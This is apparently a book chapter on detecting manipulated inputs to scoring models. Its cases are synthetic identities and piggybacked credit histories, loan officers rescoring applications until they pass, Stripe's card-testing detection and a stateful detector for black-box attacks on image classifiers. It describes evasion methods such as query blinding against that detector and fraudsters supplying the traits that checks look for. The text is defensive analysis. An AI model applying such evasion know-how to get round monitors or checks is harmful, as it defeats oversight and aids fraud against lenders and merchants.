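The Federal Reserve's online guide *How to Spot a Synthetic* also lists large unsecured debts, many recent credit inquiries and newly issued contact details as signs of a synthetic identity. According to the guide, no single sign is normally enough to identify one.

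Other signs on the lists appear only when a lender compares files. Several people may share a Social Security number, phone number, address or internet connection, or many people may have access to the same card. According to the guide, similar customer information across accounts is the biggest indicator, but it gives no detection rates for any of the signs.

Shared details are likely to work better than missing ones, because a fraudster who runs hundreds of invented people needs somewhere to receive their mail and phone calls, and separate arrangements for each one cost money. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells identity checks, recounts a much larger case that the Federal Reserve used as an illustration. It involved more than 7,000 synthetic identities, more than 25,000 credit cards and dozens of sham companies, with confirmed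 losses of over $200 million.

An anomaly detector that uses only the values in one application can't identify details shared between applications. The lender first has to compute an aggregated feature, such as the number of other applicants who gave the same phone number in the past year. Honest people also share details. A family may have one phone number, and hundreds of students may live at one address.

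### Authorized users and the FICO 08 score

A fabricated file can acquire a long history quickly if someone adds the invented person to an old credit card account as an authorized user, who may use the account without being liable for the debt. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, explains that this affects credit scores because the bureaus show the account's full history on the authorized user's report, no matter when the user joined. Someone who joined last month can therefore appear to have managed a card well for 15 years.

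This arrangement originated in fair lending law. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Women had complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. Regulation B therefore requires lenders to report the accounts that a spouse may use, and to consider those accounts when the spouse applies for credit. Lenders reported all authorized users without marking which were spouses, so scoring models could not distinguish spouses from strangers.

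In 2007, companies began to sell places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. According to an article that year on American Banker's website, cardholders typically earned $100 to $200 for sharing their history, and buyers paid as much as $5,000. The buyers usually received neither a card nor an account number. A place bought this way is a purchased attribute, so a lender that checks the bureau's file will find it there.

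Avery and colleagues estimated how much a buyer could gain. They took about 232,000 credit records from 2003 and added one excellent imaginary account to each, opened in 1987 and never paid late. They recalculated each person's score with a model that ranks people from 0 to 100. The average gain was 6.9 points, but people with two or fewer accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0 on average. About half of the subprime borrowers in that group moved up at least one credit tier, compared with only about 8% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies. The researchers deliberately chose an unusually good account, so these numbers are close to an upper limit.

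People with damaged credit, the main target of sellers' advertising, therefore had relatively little to gain. The files that gain most are short and have no negative entries, and a new synthetic identity has this kind of file.

Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, announced in 2007 that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. Large lenders had asked it to act. The change would have stopped piggybacking from affecting the score, but the company estimated that it could affect more than 40 million Americans. John Ulzheimer, a former Fair Isaac manager, told reporters that 2 to 2.5 million people could lose their scores entirely. The change would have affected married women more often than married men. In the data that Avery and colleagues used, 54% of married women had at least one authorized-user account, compared with 43% of married men.

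Fair Isaac reversed its decision in 2008. Thomas Quinn, a vice president at the company, explained why at a hearing that July, published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores* (2008). He said the company had decided to keep counting the accounts after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and that its scientists had found a way to do so while "materially reducing" the effect of piggybacking.

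Neither Quinn's opening testimony nor the company's announcement, FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, explains how the filter works. The announcement calls the filter "patent-pending" and estimates that more than 50 million people are legitimate authorized users. It gives no detection rate or false positive rate. Secrecy makes the filter harder for sellers to get around, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many purchased accounts the filter catches or how many spouses and children lose points because of it.

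Ignoring authorized-user accounts would have made the score only slightly less accurate. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad ones fell from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was larger for people with thin or short files, about whom the bureaus know little else. VantageScore, a competitor of FICO, excluded authorized-user accounts from the start of the dispute. Fair Isaac's stronger argument for keeping them was that lenders have a legal duty to consider a spouse's accounts.

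In 2020 the FTC settled with the operators of BoostMyScore, who had charged $325 to $4,000 and promised gains of 100 to 120 points. According to the law firm Orrick (2020), the FTC alleged that piggybacking had not significantly improved customers' scores as promised. Scoring companies' filters may have been working, or most customers may have had recent delinquencies and so had little to gain. The FTC said it had never determined that the practice was legal, and the settlement barred the operators from selling fake access to other people's accounts. People in the industry still describe buying a place on someone else's account as legal.

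### Finding accounts that strangers share

Lenders can look for purchased accounts themselves. *Authorized User Marketplaces* (Blumenfeld, 2019) describes a method that SentiLink uses. A seller earns more by renting the same account to many people, so the account will appear on the reports of several applicants. The lender searches its applicants' reports for authorized-user accounts with the same opening date, card company, credit limit and highest balance so far. When applicants share an account, the lender judges whether they are likely to know each other. A mother and daughter would have an obvious reason to share an account, but five people in different states with different surnames probably would not.

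The supply of borrowed credit histories can be concentrated. According to a complaint quoted by Rhode in *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*, one business paid $152,500 for a list of 220 cardholders who controlled 524 accounts and would add strangers to them for a fee.

The method depends heavily on how many applicants the lender sees. Suppose ten people rent places on one account and each applies to one lender at random. If one of them applies to a lender that receives 2% of all applications, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of the other nine will apply there too. For a lender that receives 20%, the chance is 87%. Small lenders therefore need to pool their data or hire a company that sees applications from many lenders. A seller could rent each account to fewer people, which would make matches rarer but reduce the income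 from each account.

Blumenfeld reported that SentiLink had found about 600,000 purchased authorized-user places, an average of two per buyer, which implies around 300,000 buyers. If Fair Isaac's figure of 50 million legitimate authorized users is roughly right, there were more than 160 legitimate users for every buyer. The two figures come from different companies and are 11 years apart, but they show why a lender shouldn't treat authorized-user status as suspicious in itself.

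An authorized-user account is also weak evidence that an identity is synthetic. Kratovil of SentiLink writes in *Mitigating the challenges of 'piggybacking'* that about half of the synthetic identities the company sees have at least one such account. Blumenfeld put the share among all credit reports at 21%. Together these figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which would raise a 1% prior to only 2.3%. Matching is more useful because it looks for an account shared by unconnected people. Kratovil also recommends verifying the incomes of suspected buyers, since SentiLink has seen anecdotal evidence that buyers are more likely to overstate their incomes.

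### Real people whose files look invented

Many honest people lack the same records that an invented person lacks. Someone who immigrated last year may have no relatives in the databases, no car, no property and no right to vote. An 18-year-old may have relatives on file but little else. The Federal Reserve warns that lenders who look only at the length of a credit history could deny credit to immigrants and to people who have recently left poverty or prison.

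*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025), a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimates that 2.7% of adults had no credit record in 2020 and another 9.8% had one too thin or too old to score. The two groups total about 32 million people. Such counts are uncertain, because the bureau had to cut its earlier estimate of adults without a record in 2010 from 11% to 5.8%.

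The likelihood ratio of 7 is an average over all legitimate applicants, but the errors fall unevenly among them. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 applicants, 1,000 are synthetic. If 40% of the synthetic ones have no known relatives or vehicle and the ratio is 7, about 5,660 of the 99,000 real applicants have the same gaps. If 5,000 of the real applicants are recent immigrants and 40% of them have these gaps, immigrants make up 5% of the real applicants but 2,000 of the 5,660 false alarms, or 35%. Because the gaps are as common among these immigrants as among synthetic identities, the likelihood ratio for them is 1, and the signal doesn't help distinguish them from synthetic identities.

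Some signs will also become less useful with time. One is a Social Security number issued after 2011. Nearly everyone who has one now is either a child or someone who arrived from abroad, but from 2029 most Americans turning 18 will have one too. A lender that still treated such a number as a warning would then suspect almost every new adult.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the lender does next. According to Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data*, TransUnion says that real people flagged by its model go through additional authentication, which can include review by a fraud specialist. This is much better than a refusal, but it still causes a delay, and newcomers may have fewer documents to prove who they are.

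### Evidence that the detectors work

Most of the published performance figures come from companies that sell detectors. TransUnion told Biometric Update that 85.6% of its model's fraud predictions are correct. If 1% of applicants are synthetic, this requires a detection rate about 590 times as high as the false positive rate. A model that caught half of the synthetic identities could wrongly flag only about one in 1,200 real applicants. A sevenfold signal from public data can therefore be only a small part of such a model. The 85.6% figure also doesn't measure how many synthetic identities the model misses, because a detector that flags only the obvious cases can be right about most of them.

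TransUnion also told the same outlet that about 80% of the financial services customers whose debts lenders had written off had a high synthetic identity score. If all of these customers were invented, hardship among real people would explain only about a fifth of the losses, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the score also picks up ordinary credit risk, or that the figure describes a selected group of customers.

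The claim that older tools fail has a similar weakness. The Federal Reserve cites a study by the vendor ID Analytics in which models built to detect traditional identity theft missed 85% to 95% of "potential" synthetic applicants. Without independent confirmation that these applicants were synthetic, the result mainly shows that the two kinds of model disagree. Loss estimates have the same problem. Lessard and colleagues point out that TransUnion's widely quoted exposure figure, now $3.3 billion, counts the balances on accounts that the company's own model flags.

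The independent evidence is much narrower. Avery and colleagues showed that piggybacking could raise scores substantially, but didn't test a way to detect it and considered it "difficult if not impossible" to identify from bureau data. Criminal cases confirm that large groups of synthetic identities exist. No public, independent measurement appears to exist of how many synthetic identities any detector catches, or how many real people it flags.

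Such a test would be expensive because a lender would have to choose applicants at random, including those no detector flagged, and establish whether each one exists. At SentiLink's rate of 0.58%, checking 10,000 applicants would turn up about 58 synthetic identities. A detector that caught half of them would have a measured detection rate of 50%, give or take 13 percentage points. Past losses can't easily be used instead, because lenders often record a bust-out as an ordinary unpaid debt.

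### Supplying the missing traits

Some gaps are much easier to fill than others. Fraudsters can build up account age and repayment history over time, or buy an account that already has them. They also fabricate identity documents and social media profiles, and some apply in person to make an invented applicant more convincing. Checking that such things exist becomes much less useful once fraudsters know about the check. Records that an outside body creates for its own purposes, such as a vehicle registration, are harder to obtain because they normally require a real car or a real transaction. Each extra record also adds to the cost of an identity and might link it to other identities.

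Generative AI makes it easier to fabricate the details on a credit application. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* describes how fraudsters use it to produce plausible personal details, utility bills and identity documents, and to pass the facial checks that some banks require. Software can then submit applications to many lenders and imitate normal spending on the accounts it opens. Consistency checks become less useful, because a generated applicant can easily have a job, income and address that fit together. Checking a government database directly still works, because forging a car's registration document doesn't add the car to the database.

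It is less clear how much fraudsters have used these tools. Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026) reports that LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another seller of fraud detection, found synthetic identities in 11% of frauds in 2025, an eightfold increase in one year. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025* describes the rise as a sign that fraudsters are investing in generative AI. The Federal Reserve's article also mentions an eightfold increase, but it takes the number from a recent report without confirming it independently.

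US figures suggest slower growth. Mitek and Datos Insights project that losses on unsecured credit from synthetic identities will exceed $3.1 billion in 2026, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, according to CFO Dive. This is an increase of a little under 10% a year. TransUnion's exposure figure rose by 3% in 2024. SentiLink's estimated rate fell from about 0.67% to 0.48% of applications during the second half of 2025. According to SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026), the rate fell modestly again in the first half of 2026 and stayed within the company's historical range of 0.5% to 0.9%.

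These findings can all be true at once, because LexisNexis measures a share of frauds worldwide, while SentiLink measures a share of applications to its own clients. The companies may also define the crime differently, a problem that the Federal Reserve (2019) raised. None of the figures separates applications made with generative AI from the rest, so they can't show how much of any change is due to generative AI.

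SentiLink's steady rate doesn't prove that little has changed, either. The company calculates it by adding up the probabilities its models assign to each application. If generated identities became good enough to get low scores from those models, the estimated rate would stay flat or fall while the real one rose.

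## Repeated scoring of the same loan application at a European bank

Bank employees can also craft inputs, and they often have better access to the model than applicants do. A loan officer can enter a customer's details, see the rating, change a figure and try again within seconds. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied this behavior at a major European bank, where a little-used archive had kept every attempt.

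### How the bank scored loans and paid its officers

The data cover 242,011 applications for consumer loans at more than 1,000 branches between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's model combined five scores into a rating for each application, from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). Four scores were based, respectively, on information from an outside credit agency, personal details such as age and sex, the customer's account with the bank, and any earlier loans there. The fifth, the financial score, was based on the income, costs, assets and liabilities that the loan officer typed in.

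The software rejected any application whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating, which Berg and colleagues call a scoring trial. Officers ran 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 per application.

Loan officers had good reason to score an application again, because the bank paid them a fee for each loan they made. The fee was part of a bonus worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, and the bonus did not depend on whether borrowers repaid. A better rating also raised the fee, but getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to the officer as improving its rating by one notch. The bank also compiled rankings of its officers at least once a week.

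Checks on the officers were light. They had to file documents such as a salary certificate and a copy of the customer's identity card. The risk department later inspected a random sample of files, but nobody checked every file before the bank granted the loan.

These officers therefore had black-box access on very generous terms, since every trial showed them a rating and another one cost them nothing.

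### Five trials in thirteen minutes

Berg and colleagues reproduce the full history of one application for a 4,000-euro loan on May 4, 2009, when the cut-off was 11.

| Trial | Time | Monthly income (€) | Liabilities (€) | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:03:24 pm | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 2 | 4:14:28 pm | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 3 | 4:15:00 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Rejection by the officer |
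| 4 | 4:15:31 pm | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 5 | 4:16:23 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The change in liabilities mattered so much because two ratios largely determine the financial score, and both have liabilities as the denominator: assets divided by liabilities, and income minus costs, divided by liabilities. The customer had assets of 1,800 euros and monthly costs of 1,080 euros. Cutting the recorded liabilities to 10,000 euros raised the first ratio from 7.8% to 18% and the second from 3.8% to 8.7%. The extra 50 euros of income had barely moved the second ratio and left the first unchanged.

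Berg and colleagues conclude that the final figure was clearly not a correction, because the officer went back to 10,000 after 19,000 failed. An officer who found a typing error might well change 23,000 to 19,000, but this officer may have been looking for a smaller change that would still pass.

The bank's official systems kept only the fifth trial and deleted the other four, so the official record showed a customer with debts of 10,000 euros and an acceptable rating. These values are allowed and consistent with each other, so they would pass basic input validation and give an anomaly detector nothing obvious to flag. The rating of 11 is exactly at the cut-off, but more than 16,000 applications after January 2009 received an 11 on their first trial.

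Only a risk management system kept the earlier trials, archiving each one separately. Loan officers were generally unaware of this system, and the bank's risk department had rarely used it. If the bank later refitted its model on the official records, the model would also learn from the altered figures.

### The jump at the cut-off

If officers retried to get loans approved, we would expect them to retry most after a narrow failure. This can be tested because the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 on January 1, 2009, in response to the financial crisis, without changing the rating model or the officers' sales targets. The table shows the average number of trials by the rating an application received first.

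| First rating | Cut-off at 14 | Cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

The number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15 under the old rule, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. Customers with a first rating of 12 had not become harder to describe, so the new cut-off is the most likely reason for the extra trials. After adjusting for the customer, the loan and the officer, Berg and colleagues still found roughly 30% more trials when the first trial failed.

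Most of the repetition was still ordinary. For customers first rated 12, the new cut-off accounted for 0.83 of the average 2.76 trials, so about 70% of the trials would probably have taken place anyway. Even customers with the best possible rating averaged almost 1.5 trials, perhaps because they asked about different loan amounts.

Officers mostly edited the values they controlled. When the first trial failed, the financial score improved substantially by the last trial, while the outside agency's score and the scores based on the bank's own records hardly changed. Officers also ran fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depend more on account history.

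About 35,400 applications failed on the first trial, and roughly 5,600 of those (16%) passed on the last.

### Repeated trials and default

After the cut-off changed, 3.7% of loans that took more than two trials defaulted within 12 months, compared with 2.3% of loans that took one or two. The gap was almost as large before the change.

Much of the evidence for manipulation is that this gap in default rates appears mainly at the cut-off rating. Berg and colleagues compared loans that ended up with the same rating. When the cut-off was 14, loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted 12.1% of the time if they had taken more than two trials and 7.1% of the time otherwise. When the cut-off was 11, the rates for loans with a final rating of 11 were 10.1% and 7.8%. At the other ratings, the differences were mostly small and went in both directions.

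The average effect across all loans is modest. An increase of one standard deviation, from one trial to 2.63, adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to the default rate, after adjusting for the final rating and other characteristics. The average default rate was 2.49%, so this is a relative increase of 12–16%, which the paper's introduction gives as 10–15%.

Among loans with several trials, taking one minute per trial instead of a day was associated with a default rate about 0.6 percentage points higher. Reducing recorded costs by 20% was associated with an increase of about 0.5 points, and halving recorded liabilities with an increase of about 0.14 points. Raising recorded income or assets had no measurable effect. Berg and colleagues suggest that this is because loan officers had to document income and assets but could simply leave out a debt.

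These default figures come from the 2013 working paper. In the abstract of the journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl instead estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They also report that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and that low performers manipulated more toward the end of the year.

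### Could the officers have been correcting mistakes?

An honest officer might recheck the figures after a rejection, and this alone could produce a jump in trials at the cut-off. Rechecking could also raise ratings on average, because officers would fix errors that hurt their customers but miss those that helped.

The default rates are harder to explain as the result of accurate corrections. If the new figures were accurate, a loan whose rating changed from 12 to 11 should default about as often as any other loan rated 11. Customers with complicated finances might need more trials and also be riskier than their ratings suggest, but then repeated trials should go with more defaults at every rating, and they do so mainly at the cut-off. Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating helped predict default but the later change in rating did not, although real corrections should have added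 some information about the borrower.

Still, many of the repeated trials at the cut-off may have been honest. Suppose honest cases with a final rating of 11 defaulted at the usual 7.8% and manipulated ones at twice that rate. Then only about 29% of the loans with more than two trials would have to be manipulated to produce the observed default rate of 10.1%.

### A detector built from the log

Berg and colleagues' results suggest four signals that a bank could compute from a log of trials, though the researchers did not build a detector. The 4,000-euro loan shows all four signals.

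| Signal | More suspicious when | In the 4,000-euro loan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | There are many | 5 |
| Time between trials | It is short | About 3 minutes on average |
| Direction of edits | Debts or costs fall | Debts fell by 57% |
| First rating | It narrowly misses the cut-off | 12, with a cut-off of 11 |

One of the paper's regressions includes the first three signals together. By its estimates, this loan was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to default than a similar one with two trials a day apart and no change in debts. The increase is large compared with the average default rate, but far too small to justify refusing a customer. It may be larger for this loan, because the regression averages over all ratings and the effect is concentrated at the cut-off.

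A rule based only on the number of trials would work poorly. The published default rates imply that loans with more than two trials made up a little under a fifth of all loans and about a quarter of defaults. More than 96% of the loans with more than two trials did not default in the first year. That figure is not a false positive rate for manipulation, since a borrower with a falsified file may repay and an honest one may default. Nobody compared the edited figures with the customers' true circumstances, so the detection rate is unknown.

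Checking only applications that failed first and passed later would be much more practical. There were 5,600 such cases, about 215 a month across the bank, or roughly one per branch every five months. An employee without a sales target could ask for a bank statement in every case, including the honest corrections.

Some evidence suggests that a second reviewer helps. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank where a risk manager on a fixed salary had to approve the riskier ones. Some officers might have changed their inputs to avoid this review, so Berg used the logged first inputs to identify applications that should have received it. Review reduced default rates by more than 50%, even though the risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. The estimate covers risky mortgages in general rather than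 edited files. A bank could also choose which applications to review by applying its rule to the first inputs rather than the last.

### The JPMorgan Chase memo

A memo that circulated at JPMorgan Chase during the US housing boom openly recommended repeated scoring. *The Prevalence and Impact of Misstated Incomes on Mortgage Loan Applications* (Blackburn and Vermilyea, 2010) quotes its advice for applications that the bank's software had not approved: "try resubmitting with slightly higher income." The memo suggested adding $500 to income and doing the same for assets. The advice concerned loans for which applicants could state their income and assets without verification.

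According to HousingWire's *It's always the weakest link*, Chase account executives distributed the memo to outside mortgage brokers. Chase fired one account executive for sending it, and she said she had not written it. *How to Get an "Iffy" loan approved at JPM Chase* (2008) reports that a Chase spokesperson denied the memo was official policy. It is unclear how many brokers followed the advice.

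An income that is $500 too high looks normal in a single file, but a log of submissions would show the same borrower's income rising in small steps until the software approved the loan. The memo also recommended entering all income as base salary instead of listing bonuses and commissions separately. Calculated Risk's *more on chase and zippy tricks* (2008) argues that this advice is some evidence that the software was right to screen out unstable incomes, and that brokers were working around a useful check.

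Blackburn and Vermilyea estimated how far incomes on US mortgage applications exceeded real ones, though they did not study resubmissions. They compared incomes on applications with those that similar new homeowners reported in a government housing survey, matching the two by city, date, loan size and other details. In 2005 and 2006, the average overstatement was about $15,000 to $17,000, or 19–21%. They found no clear overstatement for government-insured loans, which required proof of income.

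A lender watching for unusual incomes would probably have missed this, because the incomes stated on applications continued their earlier upward trend and matched those of better-off borrowers in the past. The incomes that new homeowners reported in the survey fell well below that trend.

Cities with more overstatement had higher delinquency rates in 2008 and 2009, but the relationship disappeared after Blackburn and Vermilyea accounted for other factors. They could only compare cities, so their result does not rule out a link for individual loans like the one at the European bank.

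### Officers who already know what will pass

Officers who have to search for a passing value can be identified from the log. But an officer who already knows roughly which figures pass can enter them the first time, leaving a single successful trial and no edits.

If many officers had done this, first ratings should have piled up on the passing side of the cut-off. Berg and colleagues found no such pile-up, though their test was too imprecise to rule out an excess of 20%. Their published counts show 1.59 applications with a first rating of 11 for every one with a 12 before the cut-off moved to 11, and 1.72 afterward. But the ratios for neighboring pairs of ratings also rose, by 5–9%, so the change probably reflects a somewhat better mix of applicants. Officers who believed the bank deleted failed trials had little reason to hide their first attempts.

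Some manipulation may have taken only a few trials. Officers who had run more trials in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even when those loans had taken the same number of trials. Doubling an officer's recent trials was associated with a default rate about 0.4 percentage points higher, the same increase as going from one trial to 2.63 on the loan itself. Berg and colleagues suggest that experienced officers manipulate more efficiently, but busy officers may just be less careful. A single well-chosen edit needs only two trials, so manipulation could also affect loans with few trials. Default rates among loans with one or two trials rose by 65% at rating 11 after the cut-off moved there, compared with 41–51% at ratings 8 to 10, though the difference could be due to chance.

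Once officers learn that the bank reads the log, they will probably leave fewer traces in it, for example by waiting longer between trials or making fewer of them. Signals that depend on speed and repetition would weaken first. A stateful detector, which looks for patterns across many requests, could compare all of an officer's applications rather than examine each one alone. But the average officer handled only 43 applications in the period, and after the change about 15% of applications had a borderline first rating of 11 or 12. With about six borderline cases per officer, and fewer than 60 even for the busiest, a bank would struggle to distinguish dishonesty from luck.

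An outside record of the customer's debts doesn't depend on how the officer behaves. If the 23,000 euros in the example appeared in a credit agency's file, comparing that file with the application would expose the missing 13,000 euros even if the officer had entered 10,000 on the first trial.

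## Card testing and detectors that compare successive requests

Card testers try nearly the same payment on many cards, whereas the loan officers at the European bank kept changing the same customer's figures until the rating passed. Each attempt can look like an ordinary small purchase, so a company has to compare attempts to find the pattern. Payment companies have built detectors that do this, and so have researchers who protect image classifiers. The researchers have published much more than the payment companies about how well their detectors work against an adaptive attacker.

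### How card testing works

Someone who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards still work, because some have expired and banks have canceled others. According to Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, criminals find out by using a program that makes a small payment with each card or saves the card on a website without buying anything. They can then sell the working cards to people who will use them for larger purchases. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* distinguishes card testing from an enumeration attack, in which criminals guess card numbers in rapid succession until they find active ones.

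Card testers attempt payments to learn whether the bank will approve a card, not to get the goods. They choose small amounts because cardholders are less likely to notice and report them, according to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*. The merchant pays a network fee for every attempt, and more if cardholders dispute the charges. Many declined payments can also make card issuers more suspicious of the merchant's honest customers. Stripe reports that card testing can bankrupt a small merchant within hours.

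Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, gave an example of a well-hidden attack in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. The tester hides a few hundred charges of 30 or 50 cents among the hundreds of thousands of payments a large retailer receives. About 200 nearly identical requests arrive 40 seconds apart over a little more than two hours, all with the same browser description but from changing IP addresses. If the retailer handles 300,000 payments, fewer than one in a thousand is part of the attack.

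A model that scores each payment separately has little evidence of card testing. The amount is plausible, and the card's history doesn't help much because the tester uses each card only once. Detecting the attack requires comparing the 200 requests.

### Rate limits and missing labels

Between February and August 2022, Stripe tracked a surge of card testing. At the peak, it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day, and attempts had increased more than a hundredfold since 2019.

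Stripe responded in part by adding dozens of rate limiters, which cap the number of requests its system will process in a short period. The limiters had blocked nearly 40 million card tests that year by the time Stripe published its account. A rate limiter is about the simplest possible stateful detector, since it stores only a count. It works against floods of requests but not against the attack that Sands described, which sends only about 90 requests an hour. A limit low enough to stop that attack would also block a large retailer's legitimate payments, and a limit on each internet address fails if the addresses keep changing.

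Stripe also built a model that estimates whether an individual payment is a card test. Training it required correctly labeled past payments, but the card networks don't label card testing. Disputes are a poor substitute because they can arrive months later and show only that the cardholder denies making the payment, not why someone made it. A test of a canceled card normally produces no dispute, because no money moves.

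The company therefore had to produce its own labels. According to American Banker, it combines estimates of where card testing is likely with analyses of fraud patterns and manual reviews, then uses the resulting set of payments to retrain its models. In 2022, Stripe said its improvements had halved the number of attacks getting through without making it misidentify legitimate payments more often, but it didn't publish either rate.

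### The payments foundation model

In May 2025, Stripe announced a "foundation model" for payments, a large general-purpose model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Sands explains that the model turns each payment into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Stripe trained the first version to fill in hidden parts of payment records, then to place similar payments close together. The input includes the activity of the card, device and merchant over the last few minutes or the last several transactions.

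Smaller classifiers use these embeddings to make decisions, since each payment needs an answer within tens of milliseconds. Stripe detects card testing by looking at sequences of embeddings. The 200 similar requests form a dense cluster, separate from the retailer's other payments. That density is a warning sign, though an isolation forest might rate the cluster as normal because of it.

Stripe's detection rate for card testing at large businesses rose from 59% to 97%, according to Sands. Stripe advertised this as a 64% improvement, which is the relative gain (97/59 is about 1.64). The absolute gain is 38 percentage points, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 41% to 3%.

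Calculating these numbers requires knowing how many attacks took place, including those that nobody caught. Sands said Stripe first used the new model internally to suggest labels. Experts checked the suggestions, and the company retrained its older model on the confirmed ones, which made it much better. If Stripe used similar labels to calculate the 97%, any attack that both the model and the experts overlooked would be missing from the total, and the true detection rate would be lower. It is also unclear whether the 59% describes the older model before or after this retraining.

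### False positives and later figures

Neither Stripe's announcement nor Sands's interview gives a false positive rate. WhiteSight's *Stripe's Fraud Detection and Prevention System Is Secretly Its Best Salesman* reports Gautam Kedia, Stripe's head of applied machine learning, as saying that false declines did not rise. It gives no rate either, and Stripe's announcement does not include the claim.

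The jump to 97% is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a retailer with 300,000 payments a day would turn away about 3,000 honest customers. Large retailers would probably notice that many lost sales, so Stripe's actual rate is likely well under 1%, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

The Stack, a technology news site, interprets Stripe's more detailed numbers as showing big improvements for large businesses and roughly unchanged performance for others. This would make sense for card testing, since an attack on a small shop already stands out as a sudden jump in payments.

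Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (May 2026) describes fraudsters who spread stolen-card activity over several customer accounts to delay detection. It reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network were linked to people with multiple accounts, though many may only have wanted to reuse a promotional offer. Stripe's later product news doesn't update the 97% figure.

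### Measuring how similar a series of queries is

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in image recognition. A black-box attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph submits many slightly altered copies and watches how the answers change. Each submission is called a query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this series of queries instead of trying to recognize the final image. Their detector works as follows:

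1. A neural network called an encoder converts each image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give nearly the same numbers to an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy, and very different numbers to unrelated images.
2. The detector stores the numbers for each account's recent queries.
3. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored queries and averages their distances from the new one.
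4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the company cancels the account.

For a new query $q$ whose nearest stored neighbors are $q_1, \dots, q_k$, the average distance is

$$d(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(q) - E(q_i) \rVert_2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $k$ is 50. Unlike the local outlier factor, this detector flags a query for being too close to its neighbors, not too far from them.

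Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order. Using more neighbors allowed a stricter threshold at the same false positive rate, but it also let the attacker make more queries before the detector could react. The benefit leveled off at around 50 neighbors.

One of the two standard attacks tested against the detector needed an average of 14,720 queries to succeed and set off 288 alarms. The other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is about as often as a detector that needs 50 stored queries can raise one. The attacks still succeeded every time, but an attacker would have needed a new account after every alarm.

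### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues then tried to defeat their own detector. They introduced query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query so that it no longer resembles earlier ones but the answer still reveals something about the original image. Disguised queries give the attacker less reliable answers. The table shows some of their results, with queries and alarms averaged over successful attacks. The gradient attack estimates which small change would help most, and the boundary attack moves along the line where the classifier's decision changes.

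| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, no disguise | 100% | 14,700 | 288 |
| Boundary attack, learned disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Gradient attack, changed brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Gradient attack, learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Surrogate model built from queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The surrogate attack had an easier goal than the others because it did not have to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random. The most effective of the others was the gradient attack that used a second neural network trained to disguise the images. It set off an alarm about every 138 queries, so each account lasted nearly three times as long as without a disguise. When Chen and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple comparison of pixels, the same attack set off only 12 alarms. The detector's strength therefore depends heavily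 on how it measures similarity.

An attacker could also try to use a single account without setting off an alarm. If the detector stored queries for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait for it to clear them 97 times, which would take more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries, the attack would take about 970,000 queries. At the prices of the time, that would have cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended model.

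This kind of detector does not help against attackers who test only on a surrogate model built offline, because they send no series of queries for it to detect. Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with training that makes the classifier harder to fool.

### Attacks that learn from refusals

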